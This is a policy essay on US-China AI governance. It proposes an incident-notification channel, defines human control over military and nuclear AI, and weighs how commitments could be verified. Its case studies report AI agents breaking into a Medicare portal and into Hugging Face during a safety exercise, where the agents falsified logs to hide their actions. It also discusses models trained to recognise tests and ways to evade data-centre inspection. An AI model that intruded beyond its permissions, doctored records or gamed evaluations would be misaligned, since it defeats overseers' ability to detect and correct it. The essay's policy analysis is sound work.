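| What they do not share | Unreleased models or their weights, trade secrets, training data, methods of extracting sensitive data, hazardous questions and unfixed software flaws |
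| If they disagree | Publish both scoring rules and both sets of results |
| Legal effect | None for developers, unless a country adopts the test in its own rules |

Publication would let other countries use the test. That should appeal to Beijing, whose foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. Publication would also make failure visible, because everyone would know if 30 June passed without a document.

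Even this may be ambitious. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He still sees value in dialogue for building confidence and helping both governments understand the risks. A stop-command test is a low-risk way to find out whether he is too pessimistic, because neither side would lose much if the other walked away.

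The finished document would not be a shared guardrail by itself. TC260 could require Chinese developers to run the test by writing it into its mandatory standard. No American agency could do the same without a new law, though a state might. If only China acted, the two countries would share a test that only Chinese developers had to run, so the result would still be "shared wording".

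## Setting up the channel for AI incidents

The United States and China agreed in September to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, but they left the working details for later, including what would count as an incident. Making sure that each government learns of an incident soon enough to tell the other is much harder than installing a line between two offices.

### What should count as an incident

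Official descriptions of the channel differ in scope. The American proposal covered incidents that could affect national security, according to the Associated Press's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). In his speech of 10 November, Bessent said that each side would promptly tell the other about serious incidents involving its own models, according to *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report. His version is more useful because it specifies that the country whose developer built the model speaks first, but it does not define "serious". In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the fund manager Stephen Wu asks whether an incident would be a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

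Specialists who spoke to VOA differed on what would count as an incident. Paul Triolo, of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on events that do grave damage to people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing the hospital to close. His colleague Melanie Sisson divided incidents into accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, and deliberate attacks using AI.

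Triolo's trigger would produce earlier warnings, since an agent has to get into a computer before it can damage it. It would also produce many more warnings, some about minor incidents such as an agent guessing the password of an abandoned blog. Chan's trigger would seldom produce unnecessary warnings, but they could come too late to help the first victim, such as a hospital that has already lost the use of its computers. The two governments could use both triggers and assign each a different level of urgency.

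Government-backed attacks fit the channel badly, because no government will announce its own spying. In early December, Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI* relayed a New York Times report that the hackers had used Artex, an AI tool that a Chinese engineer had released for cyberdefence. Trump responded, "We spy on China, they spy on us." If the channel covered such cases, it would fill with accusations and denials. Attacks by criminals fit it better, since both governments may want to stop them.

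A definition along these lines would cover the useful cases:

> An incident is an event in which an AI system, acting without government orders, enters computers in the other country without permission, or causes or is likely to cause serious harm there.

| Level | Trigger | Who receives the message |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Unauthorised access, with no sign of serious harm | Technical duty officers |
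| Alarm | Serious physical or economic harm, or access to military systems or critical infrastructure | Duty officers and the leaders' offices |

The alarm level follows Sisson's advice that both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems or anything similarly critical. Of Wu's three examples, an AI-enabled intrusion would count unless a government had ordered it, a market crash would count if an AI system caused it, and a stolen model would count only once someone used it to do harm.

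### Who must tell their own government

Triolo said that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. *美中AI安全沟通渠道须具备什么要素* (李其 and Simon Hedlin, 2026), published in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, argues that domestic reporting is a more urgent problem than the channel itself, because the leading companies in both countries do not currently supply the information the channel would carry. No US federal law expressly requires leading AI companies to report safety incidents. Two bills that would do so, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled, and the White House Accord sets no reporting deadline.

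The deadlines that do exist come from American states, the EU and China's cybersecurity rules.

| Rules | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers, to the state's new AI office | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred |
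| EU Code of Practice | Signatories, to the AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm |
| China's cybersecurity incident reporting measures, in force since November 2025 | Network operators in China, to the authorities | 1 hour for critical infrastructure and 4 hours for most other operators, if the incident is above the lowest of four grades |

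China's reporting deadlines are by far the shortest, but they mostly apply to the organization that was attacked. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, the company would have to tell the authorities within an hour of noticing. If a Chinese laboratory's agent broke into an American power company, the damage would be on an American network, so the laboratory would probably not have to report it under these measures unless its own systems were damaged too.

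California's law binds the developer, but it defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an agent that copied a foreign database without hurting anyone would fall outside that clause. The developer might still have to report if the agent had deceived the developer's monitoring in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, but the developer would be the first to judge whether it had. New York's definitions largely follow California's, so New York's law probably has the same gap, despite its shorter deadline. California may, but need not, forward a report to the federal government.

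The EU's code comes closest, since it lists cyberattacks among the breaches that signatories must report within five days, but those reports go to Brussels. So no rule in either country clearly covers a developer's report that its model has got into a computer in the other country, which is mainly what the channel is for.

Trump's Super Intelligence Force is working on a reporting mechanism for data leaks, hacking and other AI incidents. As 李其 and Hedlin note, the force is not a regulator, and its recommendations would need enforceable measures behind them. It should propose that a developer with reasonable grounds to suspect that its model has entered an outside computer without permission must tell the government within 24 hours. The six companies that signed the Accord could start doing this voluntarily now. In China, the CAC could write the same duty into its incident measures.

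### From suspicion to reply

The limits in this timetable are suggestions, but some limits are necessary because people can take "promptly" to mean anything from an hour to a month.

| Step | Who acts | Notice | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the suspicion | Developer, to its own government | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| Check that the report is plausible and concerns the other country | Government technicians | 12 hours | 1 hour |
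| Send the message | Duty officer | At once | At once |
| Confirm receipt | Duty officer on the other side | 1 hour | 15 minutes |
| Send findings or questions | Technicians on the other side | 3 days | 6 hours |

The other country would hear of a break-in at most 36 hours after the developer suspected it, and of serious harm within two hours.

The duty officer should send the message by default. If a minister had to approve each one, notices would be delayed whenever relations were bad, which is when they would matter most. A named senior official, such as Bessent or He Lifeng, could be allowed to hold a notice for one day, with written reasons. The White House may find even that too loose, since a mistaken message could start the crisis it was meant to prevent. But most messages would pass between technicians, and only an alarm would reach the leaders.

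Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the L.A. Times that a hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much each government prioritised it. Triolo thought it would need dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Covering one desk for all 168 hours of the week takes at least five people working ordinary hours, and a desk with both a technician and a translator takes ten. That would noticeably burden CAISI, which has a $15 million budget. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which already handles attacks on American networks at all hours, could take the messages and call in CAISI for expertise on models. In China the natural counterpart is CNCERT, the national computer emergency team. The agreement should name offices rather than people,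 because people leave. KJZZ reports that Trump has just replaced the White House's cyber director after a series of technical outages.

The message should give the times of the agent's actions and the internet addresses it used, so that the other side can find the activity in its own logs. It should also state whether the agent is still running, what the developer has done to stop it, whether any government body gave the order, and when the next message will come. Officials must be able to answer "not known" to any of these, or they will wait until they know everything before sending the message.

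### The record of earlier lines

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963, after messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline carried text, and each side wrote in its own language, so nobody had to interpret a leader's words on the spot. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft heading towards the area were going to the ship's aid.

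An AI channel would mostly carry messages of that kind. The researcher Christopher LaRoche writes, in an article that The Straits Times quotes, that it is unclear how one government "would assure the other a deliberate attack was not underway" if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country.

The rules for reporting nuclear accidents offer a model for the duty to notify. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing in public until 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, to which China and the United States both belong. It requires a country to notify any state that a release of radiation may affect, to give the time, place and nature of the accident, and to keep a contact point available at all hours. But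 neighbouring countries can probably detect a large radiation leak even if a government hides it. Governments and companies have less reason to disclose an AI incident, because an agent that has concealed its actions may leave no evidence for other countries to find.

The American and Chinese militaries have had their own lines of communication, which have failed when they were needed. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to get Chinese officials to answer his calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart. Beijing refused, and the Chinese defence ministry said this was because Washington had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation. The equipment worked on that occasion, but Beijing saw a call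 as a courtesy that it could withhold to show displeasure.

Xi said in Washington in September that the two militaries should improve their crisis communication, so this attitude may be changing, but it would be unwise to rely on that. Unlike a telephone call, a written notice can help even if nobody replies, because the technicians who receive it can block the addresses it lists. If the two desks exchanged a test message every day, each would learn of a broken or abandoned line before an emergency. If a real message went unconfirmed, the sender would try the embassy and then the senior officials. The agreement should also state that a failure to reply does not signal a threat or an admission of guilt.

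### The Medicare portal and its 84 days

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal for data on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, and Australia was told on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

If OpenAI learned of the break-in on August 1, it had gone unnoticed for 44 days, and Australia waited another 40 for the warning. If OpenAI learned on August 31, the figures are 74 and 10. Either way, more than half of the 84-day delay came before OpenAI had anything to report. A 24-hour rule would have brought the warning to Australia between 45 and 75 days after the access, still far too late to keep an intruder out. The channel therefore depends on developers watching what their agents do, and a duty to report would achieve little without a duty to keep logs and read them.

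California's 15-day deadline would probably not have applied, because nobody was hurt.

If the portal had been Chinese, its operator might have noticed the breach first. If the breach was serious enough, China's measures would then have required a report within hours, and officials in Beijing would have known of an intrusion from an American company's machines but had no explanation from Washington. The channel must therefore carry questions as well as notices. Beijing would send the addresses of the machines and ask whether an American company recognised them. CISA would ask the developers and reply within a day, even if only to say that it was still looking. Bessent's description covers only notices from the country that built the model.

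### If Hugging Face had been Chinese

The July break-in at Hugging Face was larger and came to light much faster. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and press coverage of it date the attack to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. According to the Reuters account that VOA cites, nearly 700 agents took part during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done.

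Suppose the target had been a Chinese model-sharing site. Its staff discover the attack by 16 July and report it to the CAC. Officials there see hundreds of coordinated intruders working from American machines and covering their tracks. That looks like a fairly brazen government operation, so Beijing asks Washington whether it is responsible.

For the next four days, nobody in Washington can give a full answer, because OpenAI does not know either. American officials can honestly write only that they ordered no such attack, are asking the developers, and will write again tomorrow. A guilty government would write the same thing, but the message would still give Beijing a reason to wait before retaliating, which four days of silence would not.

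Under the suggested timetable, OpenAI would tell the government by 21 July, and Beijing would hear by the 22nd at the latest. The notice might read:

> This is a notice-level message. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents under test at an American company entered your platform without permission. No US government body ordered this. The company discovered the intrusion on 20 July and is containing the agents. We have attached the internet addresses they used and the times of their actions. We do not yet know whether they copied data. We will write again in 24 hours.

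The list of times would persuade Beijing more than the denial would. If it included actions that the Chinese platform had never made public, the platform's staff could match them against their own records and confirm that the Americans had found the right system. This would not prove that nobody gave an order. In the real case, some evidence on that came on 26 August, when METR reported that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring software worked. An outside investigation of that kind, shared with the other side, would be more convincing than any assurance from the White House, though METR's took more than a month.

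The procedure has a gap when the roles are reversed. If a Chinese lab's agents attacked an American site during an internal test, the lab might have no duty to tell the CAC, and Beijing would probably learn of the attack from Washington.

A government could also abuse the procedure by hacking a target on purpose and then blaming an escaped agent. Having a channel would make this excuse more effective because it would sound routine. But the excuse would become less believable each time a government used it against the same target, since agents that escaped by accident would be unlikely to repeatedly break into the same defence ministry's systems.

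### False alarms, weaknesses and admissions

A rule based on suspicion will produce mistakes. Suppose American developers reported 200 suspected break-ins a year with a connection to China, and 20 were real. If government technicians caught three-quarters of the errors and let every real case through, Beijing would receive 65 messages a year, or five to six a month, and 45 of the 65 would be false. A technical desk can handle that many if the sender withdraws each mistake as soon as it finds it, but leaders would stop listening after the third or fourth mistake. An alarm should therefore require evidence of harm or of access to critical systems, not just suspicion that a model was involved.

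Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. As in an exchange of cyber tests, the most dangerous detail to share is an unfixed software flaw. Since 2021 Chinese rules have required software makers to report newly found flaws to the industry ministry within two days, and American officials worry that China's intelligence services see these reports. Chinese officials have the same reason to worry about the NSA, which collects flaws for its own operations. The notice should therefore identify the affected computers but leave out the attack method until the software's maker has fixed the flaw. This may leave the victim exposed for longer, but the developer could reduce this risk by telling the victim and the software maker directly.

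Companies will also fear that a notice will be treated as an admission of fault. Their lawyers would advise them to wait for certainty, which could take weeks. California already exempts incident reports from public records requests, and a federal rule could go further by barring their use as evidence in court. The agreement between the governments could say that a notice admits no fault and that the recipient will not publish it. The nuclear convention similarly lets states use what they receive without restriction unless the sender gave it in confidence. No court would enforce a promise of confidentiality between Washington and Beijing, so either side could leak a notice during a dispute. The other would probably respond by sending fewer notices.

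### Is the channel operating?

Nothing that either government had published by early December shows that the channel has been set up. On 24 September a reporter asked China's foreign ministry to confirm the emergency line that Bessent had described, and the spokesperson referred the question to the responsible department, according to Yicai's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线?* (2026). China's list of outcomes confirmed the channel the next day. By 10 November Bessent was still saying that the two countries were establishing it, according to the version of his speech in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Xi did not mention the channel in his remarks on AI in Shenzhen, as reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

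The Taiwanese outlet United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that the next session of the dialogue was due on 27 November. That would explain why no separate AI meeting was reported around the Shenzhen summit. Neither government seems to have announced a result, and neither has named an office to answer the line.

The political obstacles look manageable. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". But an exchange of messages between two duty desks is not governance. Experts who spoke to VOA thought that an initial exchange about recent incidents would be enough to show that both sides were serious. The Medicare and Hugging Face cases would suit such an exchange well, because both are already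 public and neither harmed China. Officials could rehearse them as if the victim were Chinese and see where their own procedures stopped.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami this month. Lianhe Zaobao's *美国会换届在即* (2026) reports that Qiu Wenxing, a senior diplomat at China's embassy in Washington, wants 2027 to be a "year of implementation". The two countries could start implementing the channel by each naming an office and a telephone number, then checking that a test message gets a reply.

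## Defining human control over military and nuclear decisions

Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This was the most specific result on AI that American officials reported from Shenzhen, but "involved" could describe an officer who approves every shot or one who switched on the weapon an hour before it fired.

### Bessent's three wordings

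Bessent described the understanding in three ways in a CNBC interview on 20 November 2026, quoted in a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's name for AI). He added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later he said nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

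A rule requiring human control over "any military decisions" would cover a patrol boat's choice of target. A rule limited to "major military actions" would allow machines to decide on smaller ones. A rule about launching operations is the weakest, since a general could order an offensive and then let software choose every target.

VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks contained the understanding. According to China's readout, as relayed by Global Times, Xi called for AI to stay "under human control". Taken literally, that is stricter than Bessent's version, because it has no exception for minor actions. But the readout does not mention military systems, as the Czech site volny.centrum.cz points out in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Xi had also used almost the same phrase at the White House in September, when talking about AI development in general.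 His call is therefore weak evidence that he accepted a rule about weapons.

The lists of officials at the meeting are another reason for caution. United Daily News names seven Americans and eight Chinese who accompanied the presidents, including finance, trade and foreign policy officials, but nobody from either defence ministry. Two presidents can agree on a military principle without their defence ministers, but someone would still have to turn it into orders for commanders, and Bessent's department has no authority to do so.

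### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Xi had accepted a narrower limit two years earlier. On 16 November 2024, he and President Biden met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments' accounts of the meeting include this.

| | November 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Biden and Xi | Trump and Xi |
| Scope | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Military decisions that use AI, or only major ones |
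| Human role | "Control" | "Involved" |
| American source | White House readout | Bessent's interview |
| Chinese source | Official readout | None for the military rule |

The 2026 understanding covers far more weapons than the 2024 statement, but its wording is weaker, because an officer who is merely told that an attack has begun is involved in some sense but controls nothing. The 2024 statement is also much better evidence of an agreement, because each government published it. It rates as shared wording on the scale for comparing guardrails, a level that Bessent's version of the 2026 understanding does not yet reach.

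Even the 2024 wording leaves a large gap, because it covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. If he had believed the warning and reported it to his superiors, Soviet leaders would still have had full control of the decision, but they would have based it on a machine's mistake.

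The United States had already tried to close this gap. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision on nuclear weapons. In Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed an international blueprint on military AI that contained similar language, but China did not. Two months later, Xi and Biden agreed on the narrower sentence, so Beijing may object to rules about warning and advice but not to a rule about the final decision.

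The leaders could have repeated the 2024 sentence in Shenzhen. Their joint declaration with Vladimir Putin (Global Times, *Full text*, 2026) has a paragraph on nuclear weapons, but it mentions neither AI nor human control. The declaration promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but sets no time frame (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). AI in warning systems would be an obvious subject for that dialogue.

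### Sixty drones and three minutes

Suppose a warship with a crew of 300 carries a swarm of small interceptor drones. Its radar detects 60 attacking drones ten kilometres away, flying at 50 metres per second. The interceptors must receive their orders before the attackers come within one kilometre, which leaves 180 seconds.

If a human must approve each strike, one officer who takes five seconds per target can approve 36 strikes in three minutes, and the other 24 drones get through. A second officer could handle those 24, but two officers would not be enough against missiles flying at 300 metres per second, which would leave each officer only 30 seconds, enough for six approvals.

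Approval in advance works much faster. The captain orders the swarm to attack anything that flies towards the ship within ten kilometres during the next hour, and the interceptors can then attack all 60. But circumstances can change after the order, and a rescue helicopter that arrives 40 minutes later also fits the captain's description. The longer the period and the larger the area, the less the captain's approval has to do with any particular strike. At the extreme, an admiral could approve a month of autonomous operations across an ocean and claim that a human had been involved.

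Under supervision, the swarm chooses its own targets while an officer watches and can stop it. This arrangement can also handle 60 drones, and the officer might save the helicopter. But new targets would appear on the screen every three seconds on average, so the officer would have to spot the helicopter almost at once. The enemy might also jam the radio link, leaving the officer unable to stop the swarm. Someone has to decide beforehand whether the interceptors should then carry on or return to the ship.

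Navies tend to combine these methods. The American Phalanx gun, which has protected ships since 1980, can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself once the crew switches it to automatic, and the crew can switch it off again. China's navy has similar guns. A rule requiring approval of every shot would ban the automatic use of weapons both countries have relied on for decades.

### What American and Chinese policy already allow

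The main American policy, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve each strike, and it does not ban autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Most of these weapons need approval from senior Pentagon officials before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive this review if the military need is urgent.

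A supervised system that defends a crewed ship against a sudden or overwhelming attack is exempt from the senior review if it targets only objects, such as drones and missiles, and not people.

The directive's current text dates from January 2023. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon still cited it in February 2026, so it remained in place for at least the first year of Trump's second term. The text may change, since it is internal policy that the Pentagon can rewrite without Congress. In September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgement and accountability in military AI, but Congress has not passed them.

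China's public position comes mainly from papers it has submitted to the United Nations. In 2018 its diplomats supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The ban is much less strict than it sounds beside American policy, because China's definition covers weapons that hardly any army would want. In a 2022 paper, China described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their operation, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. "Acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous as long as humans can suspend them at any time and they comply with the laws of war.

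| Meaning of "involved" | American directive | China's stated position |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each strike | Allowed | Allowed |
| Approving in advance, with no way to stop | Allowed after senior review | Not "acceptable", but not clearly "unacceptable" |
| Supervising, with power to stop | Allowed, without senior review for the ship | Allowed |

Both countries could therefore use the swarm under supervision without changing their policies. They differ on weapons that nobody can recall after launch. American policy allows them if senior officials approve. Under China's paper, they can fall between the two categories, because a weapon may be impossible to stop and still distinguish a warship from a ferry. China has also published nothing on how its armed forces review such weapons that is as detailed as the American directive, so its diplomatic papers are poor evidence of what its commanders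 may do.

Neither government has been keen to turn its position into an international commitment. According to the Russian magazine Profil, diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for over a decade, and the United States, Russia and Israel have usually argued that existing humanitarian law is enough. In February 2026, at a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of 20 principles, which affirmed human responsibility for weapons that use AI and encouraged clear chains of command. The United States and China declined to sign, although both had endorsed a vaguer call to action at the first such summit, in The Hague in 2023.

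The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters at the Spanish summit that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their rivals. If he is right, a deal between the United States and China might succeed where a broad declaration failed, since each country mainly fears being at a disadvantage to the other. It is also possible that neither wants any limits, and that Bessent's version was acceptable because it was too vague to impose one.

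### Approving what the machine recommends

Kitsch Liao, an associate director of the Global China Hub at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. Unless armed forces clearly define which decisions must stay with humans, he said, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. He expects fatal mistakes to recur until one is catastrophic enough to force a rethink.

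This problem is older than modern AI. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence system classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The human crew operating the Patriot had very little time to decide. They trusted the system's classification and fired, killing both airmen aboard the jet.

The strictest reading of "involved", in which an officer approves every target, is not always the safest. On the warship, an officer who approves 36 targets in three minutes has no time to examine any of them properly, and he will probably stop trying after the first 20 correct recommendations. An officer who watches for aircraft that don't belong, without approving each target, might prevent more mistakes. A commander who sets a narrow area and a short time limit before the attack can decide calmly, which nobody can do once the drones are three minutes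 away.

Slowing the machine down is the obvious remedy, but a crew that takes longer to decide may lose the ship, and Liao's argument does not remove that risk. An attacker has more room for delay than a defender, because the attacker usually chooses when to begin. The same is true, with far higher stakes, of a decision to use nuclear weapons before any enemy weapon has landed.

Liao also thinks there are too few concrete scenarios of how an AI mistake could start, escalate or prolong a war, and wants experts to work them out in advance. American and Chinese officers could begin with the ship scenario. If one of the 60 objects turned out to be the other country's crewed aircraft, a defensive action that nobody considered major could start a war.

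### What a written version would have to define

In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), Udinmwen notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. The hardest word to define is "major". Officials could measure an action by the number of troops, the expected deaths or the importance of the target, but a single drone that destroys an early-warning radar might matter more than a battle between two brigades. A written version would be better if it dropped the word and listed the decisions that need a human.

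The text should also limit what counts as "military decisions" and concentrate on the use of force. AI can sort drone footage, rank threats and plan fuel deliveries, and an army that needed a human for every such step would hardly use AI. The text should also cover military cyberattacks, since an AI agent that shuts down a port's computers may do as much damage as a bomb. Since the two governments use different names for AI, the text should describe the systems it covers by what they do.

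A short version might read:

Only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons, and they may not base that decision solely on a warning from an AI system. A named commander must approve any attack, including a cyberattack, in which an AI system selects the targets. The approval must state the kinds of target, the area and the time limit. A human must be able to stop the attack, and the system must stop by itself if it loses contact. A crew may let an AI system defend its ship, aircraft or base without approving each shot, if the system fires only at uncrewed weapons and a human on duty supervises it.

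The ship's swarm would comply with the fourth rule as long as its software could tell a drone from a helicopter. The third rule does not apply to it, because otherwise an enemy could disable the ship's defence by jamming the radio. Naming a commander also partly settles whether the commander, the operator, the manufacturer or the state is responsible for a machine's error, a question raised in Profil.

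The third rule would probably be the most difficult for Washington. American commanders have talked about filling the Taiwan Strait with drones to slow a Chinese invasion, and China would certainly try to jam them. Drones that stopped attacking whenever they lost contact would be of little use. Beijing could accept the rule more easily, because it fits China's stated position and would weaken an American plan. The Pentagon would recognize that advantage, so the negotiators might have to settle for a time limit instead of a stop command.

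The first sentence of the draft is much easier to agree on, because Xi has already accepted it in substance. He and Trump are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. They could reaffirm the 2024 commitment there in a joint text without waiting for agreement on drones.

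## Verifying commitments while the two countries compete

Whether the United States and China can verify an AI commitment depends on what they promise. Trump and Xi could promise in Miami that only humans will decide to use nuclear weapons, but neither could check the other's promise, because the evidence would be inside secret command systems. Other promises about AI are easier to verify. Salvador, of the America First Policy Institute, thinks "technical means of verification" would let the United States make agreements with China without blind trust. But Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that any agreement imposing real limits on China would be "impossible to verify".

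| Commitment | How the other country checks it | Possible today? | Easiest way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Read it | Yes | Publish it and ignore it |
| Answer incident notices | Time the replies | Yes, once the channel works | Reply promptly with nothing useful |
| Release only agents that obey a stop command | Test the released model | Yes | Train the model to recognise the test |
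| Test every frontier model before release | Examine company records and interview staff | Partly | Leave a model out of the records |
| Limit or pause training | Monitor known data centres and search for hidden ones | Mostly proposals | Train in a hidden data centre |

### What anyone can see from outside

Anyone can check online whether a company has published a safety framework. An official in Beijing could also notice when an American company deletes a promise from its framework, but could not see whether the company ran the tests that the framework describes.

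With the incident channel, each government can time the other's replies. It cannot count the incidents the other side did not report, but it can check whether it was notified of those it discovered itself. Suppose Chinese technicians independently discover five break-ins by American AI agents in a year. If Washington were reporting 80 percent of such cases, Beijing would expect notices for about four of the five, and the chance of receiving one or none would be under 1 percent. A missing notice does not prove bad faith, however, because the developer may not have noticed the break-in, as happened for weeks with the Australian Medicare portal.

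### Testing a released model

CAISI could test DeepSeek's models without Beijing's help because DeepSeek publishes their weights, but Chinese testers can access the leading American models only through the developers' services.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND that has not had formal peer review, points out several limits of such tests. They miss models that a developer uses only in-house or that a government uses for cyberattacks. A dishonest developer might recognise the testers by their questions or internet addresses and serve them a better-behaved model. The tests also don't show why a model behaves as it does. If it helps with an attack, testers can't tell whether its safeguards were weak from the start or somebody trained them away.

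Testers could make themselves harder to recognise by buying access through ordinary accounts, but a company trying to copy the model would do the same. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains another model on the answers. Developers distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. In Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, Bessent describes distillation as "a polite scientific word for steal". On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil models, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. Beijing called the accusation "groundless".

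A broad test of scientific or hacking skill could produce thousands of expert answers, which would be excellent material for training a copy of the model, while a few hundred attempts at a stop-command test would be of little use for that purpose. The two governments could agree on registered test accounts with a limit on the number of questions, but the developer would then know which requests were tests. A laboratory in a third country such as Singapore could repeat a small sample of the tests from ordinary accounts to see whether the results matched.

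Access to a model can also disappear. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying, although the order did not require a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026). The department withdrew the order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

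If Chinese testers had been checking those models under an agreement, they would have lost access for 18 days. They could not have told whether Washington was hiding a fault or dealing with an unrelated security problem. American testers do not risk losing access in this way to a Chinese model they have already downloaded. An agreement that relies on testing released models would therefore favour the United States unless it guaranteed access for testers.

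### Checking what happens inside a data centre

A promise to test unreleased models, or to limit training, requires evidence about what a developer's chips have been doing. Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four claims that an inspector would have to confirm:

- The developer described its declared work accurately.
- The declared models have the properties it claims, such as passing a safety test.
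- Its known data centres did no undeclared work.
- It has no hidden data centres.

A cheater needs to evade only one of these checks. If each of the first three had a 90 percent chance of catching a violation, but inspectors had only a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden site, the cheater would build a hidden site and face a 20 percent risk of getting caught, however good the other checks were.

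The group describes six ways to gather the evidence.

| Method | State of development | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready to set up | A few loyal staff may keep the secret |
| Interviews with staff | Ready to set up | Staff may lie convincingly |
| Spying by intelligence agencies | In use | The findings are hard to show to anyone else |
| Devices that record data passing between chips | Needs development | The operator may disguise the work |
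| Sensors that measure power use and similar signs | Needs development | Small violations fall within the margin of error |
| Security features inside the chips | Basic versions exist | The supplier may have built in a secret flaw |

Verification methods that rely on people are the most available, but they would work unevenly in the two countries. An American engineer can report a danger to California's authorities under SB 53, while a Chinese engineer who reported one to Washington might be imprisoned for spying.

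*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a recording device that would sit where a data centre connects to the outside world and compute a short digital fingerprint of everything that passed through. The operator would keep the data, and the inspector would receive only the fingerprints. Later the inspector could pick fingerprints at random and require the operator to produce the matching data in a secure facility. If the data had been altered, its fingerprint would not match the one the inspector held.

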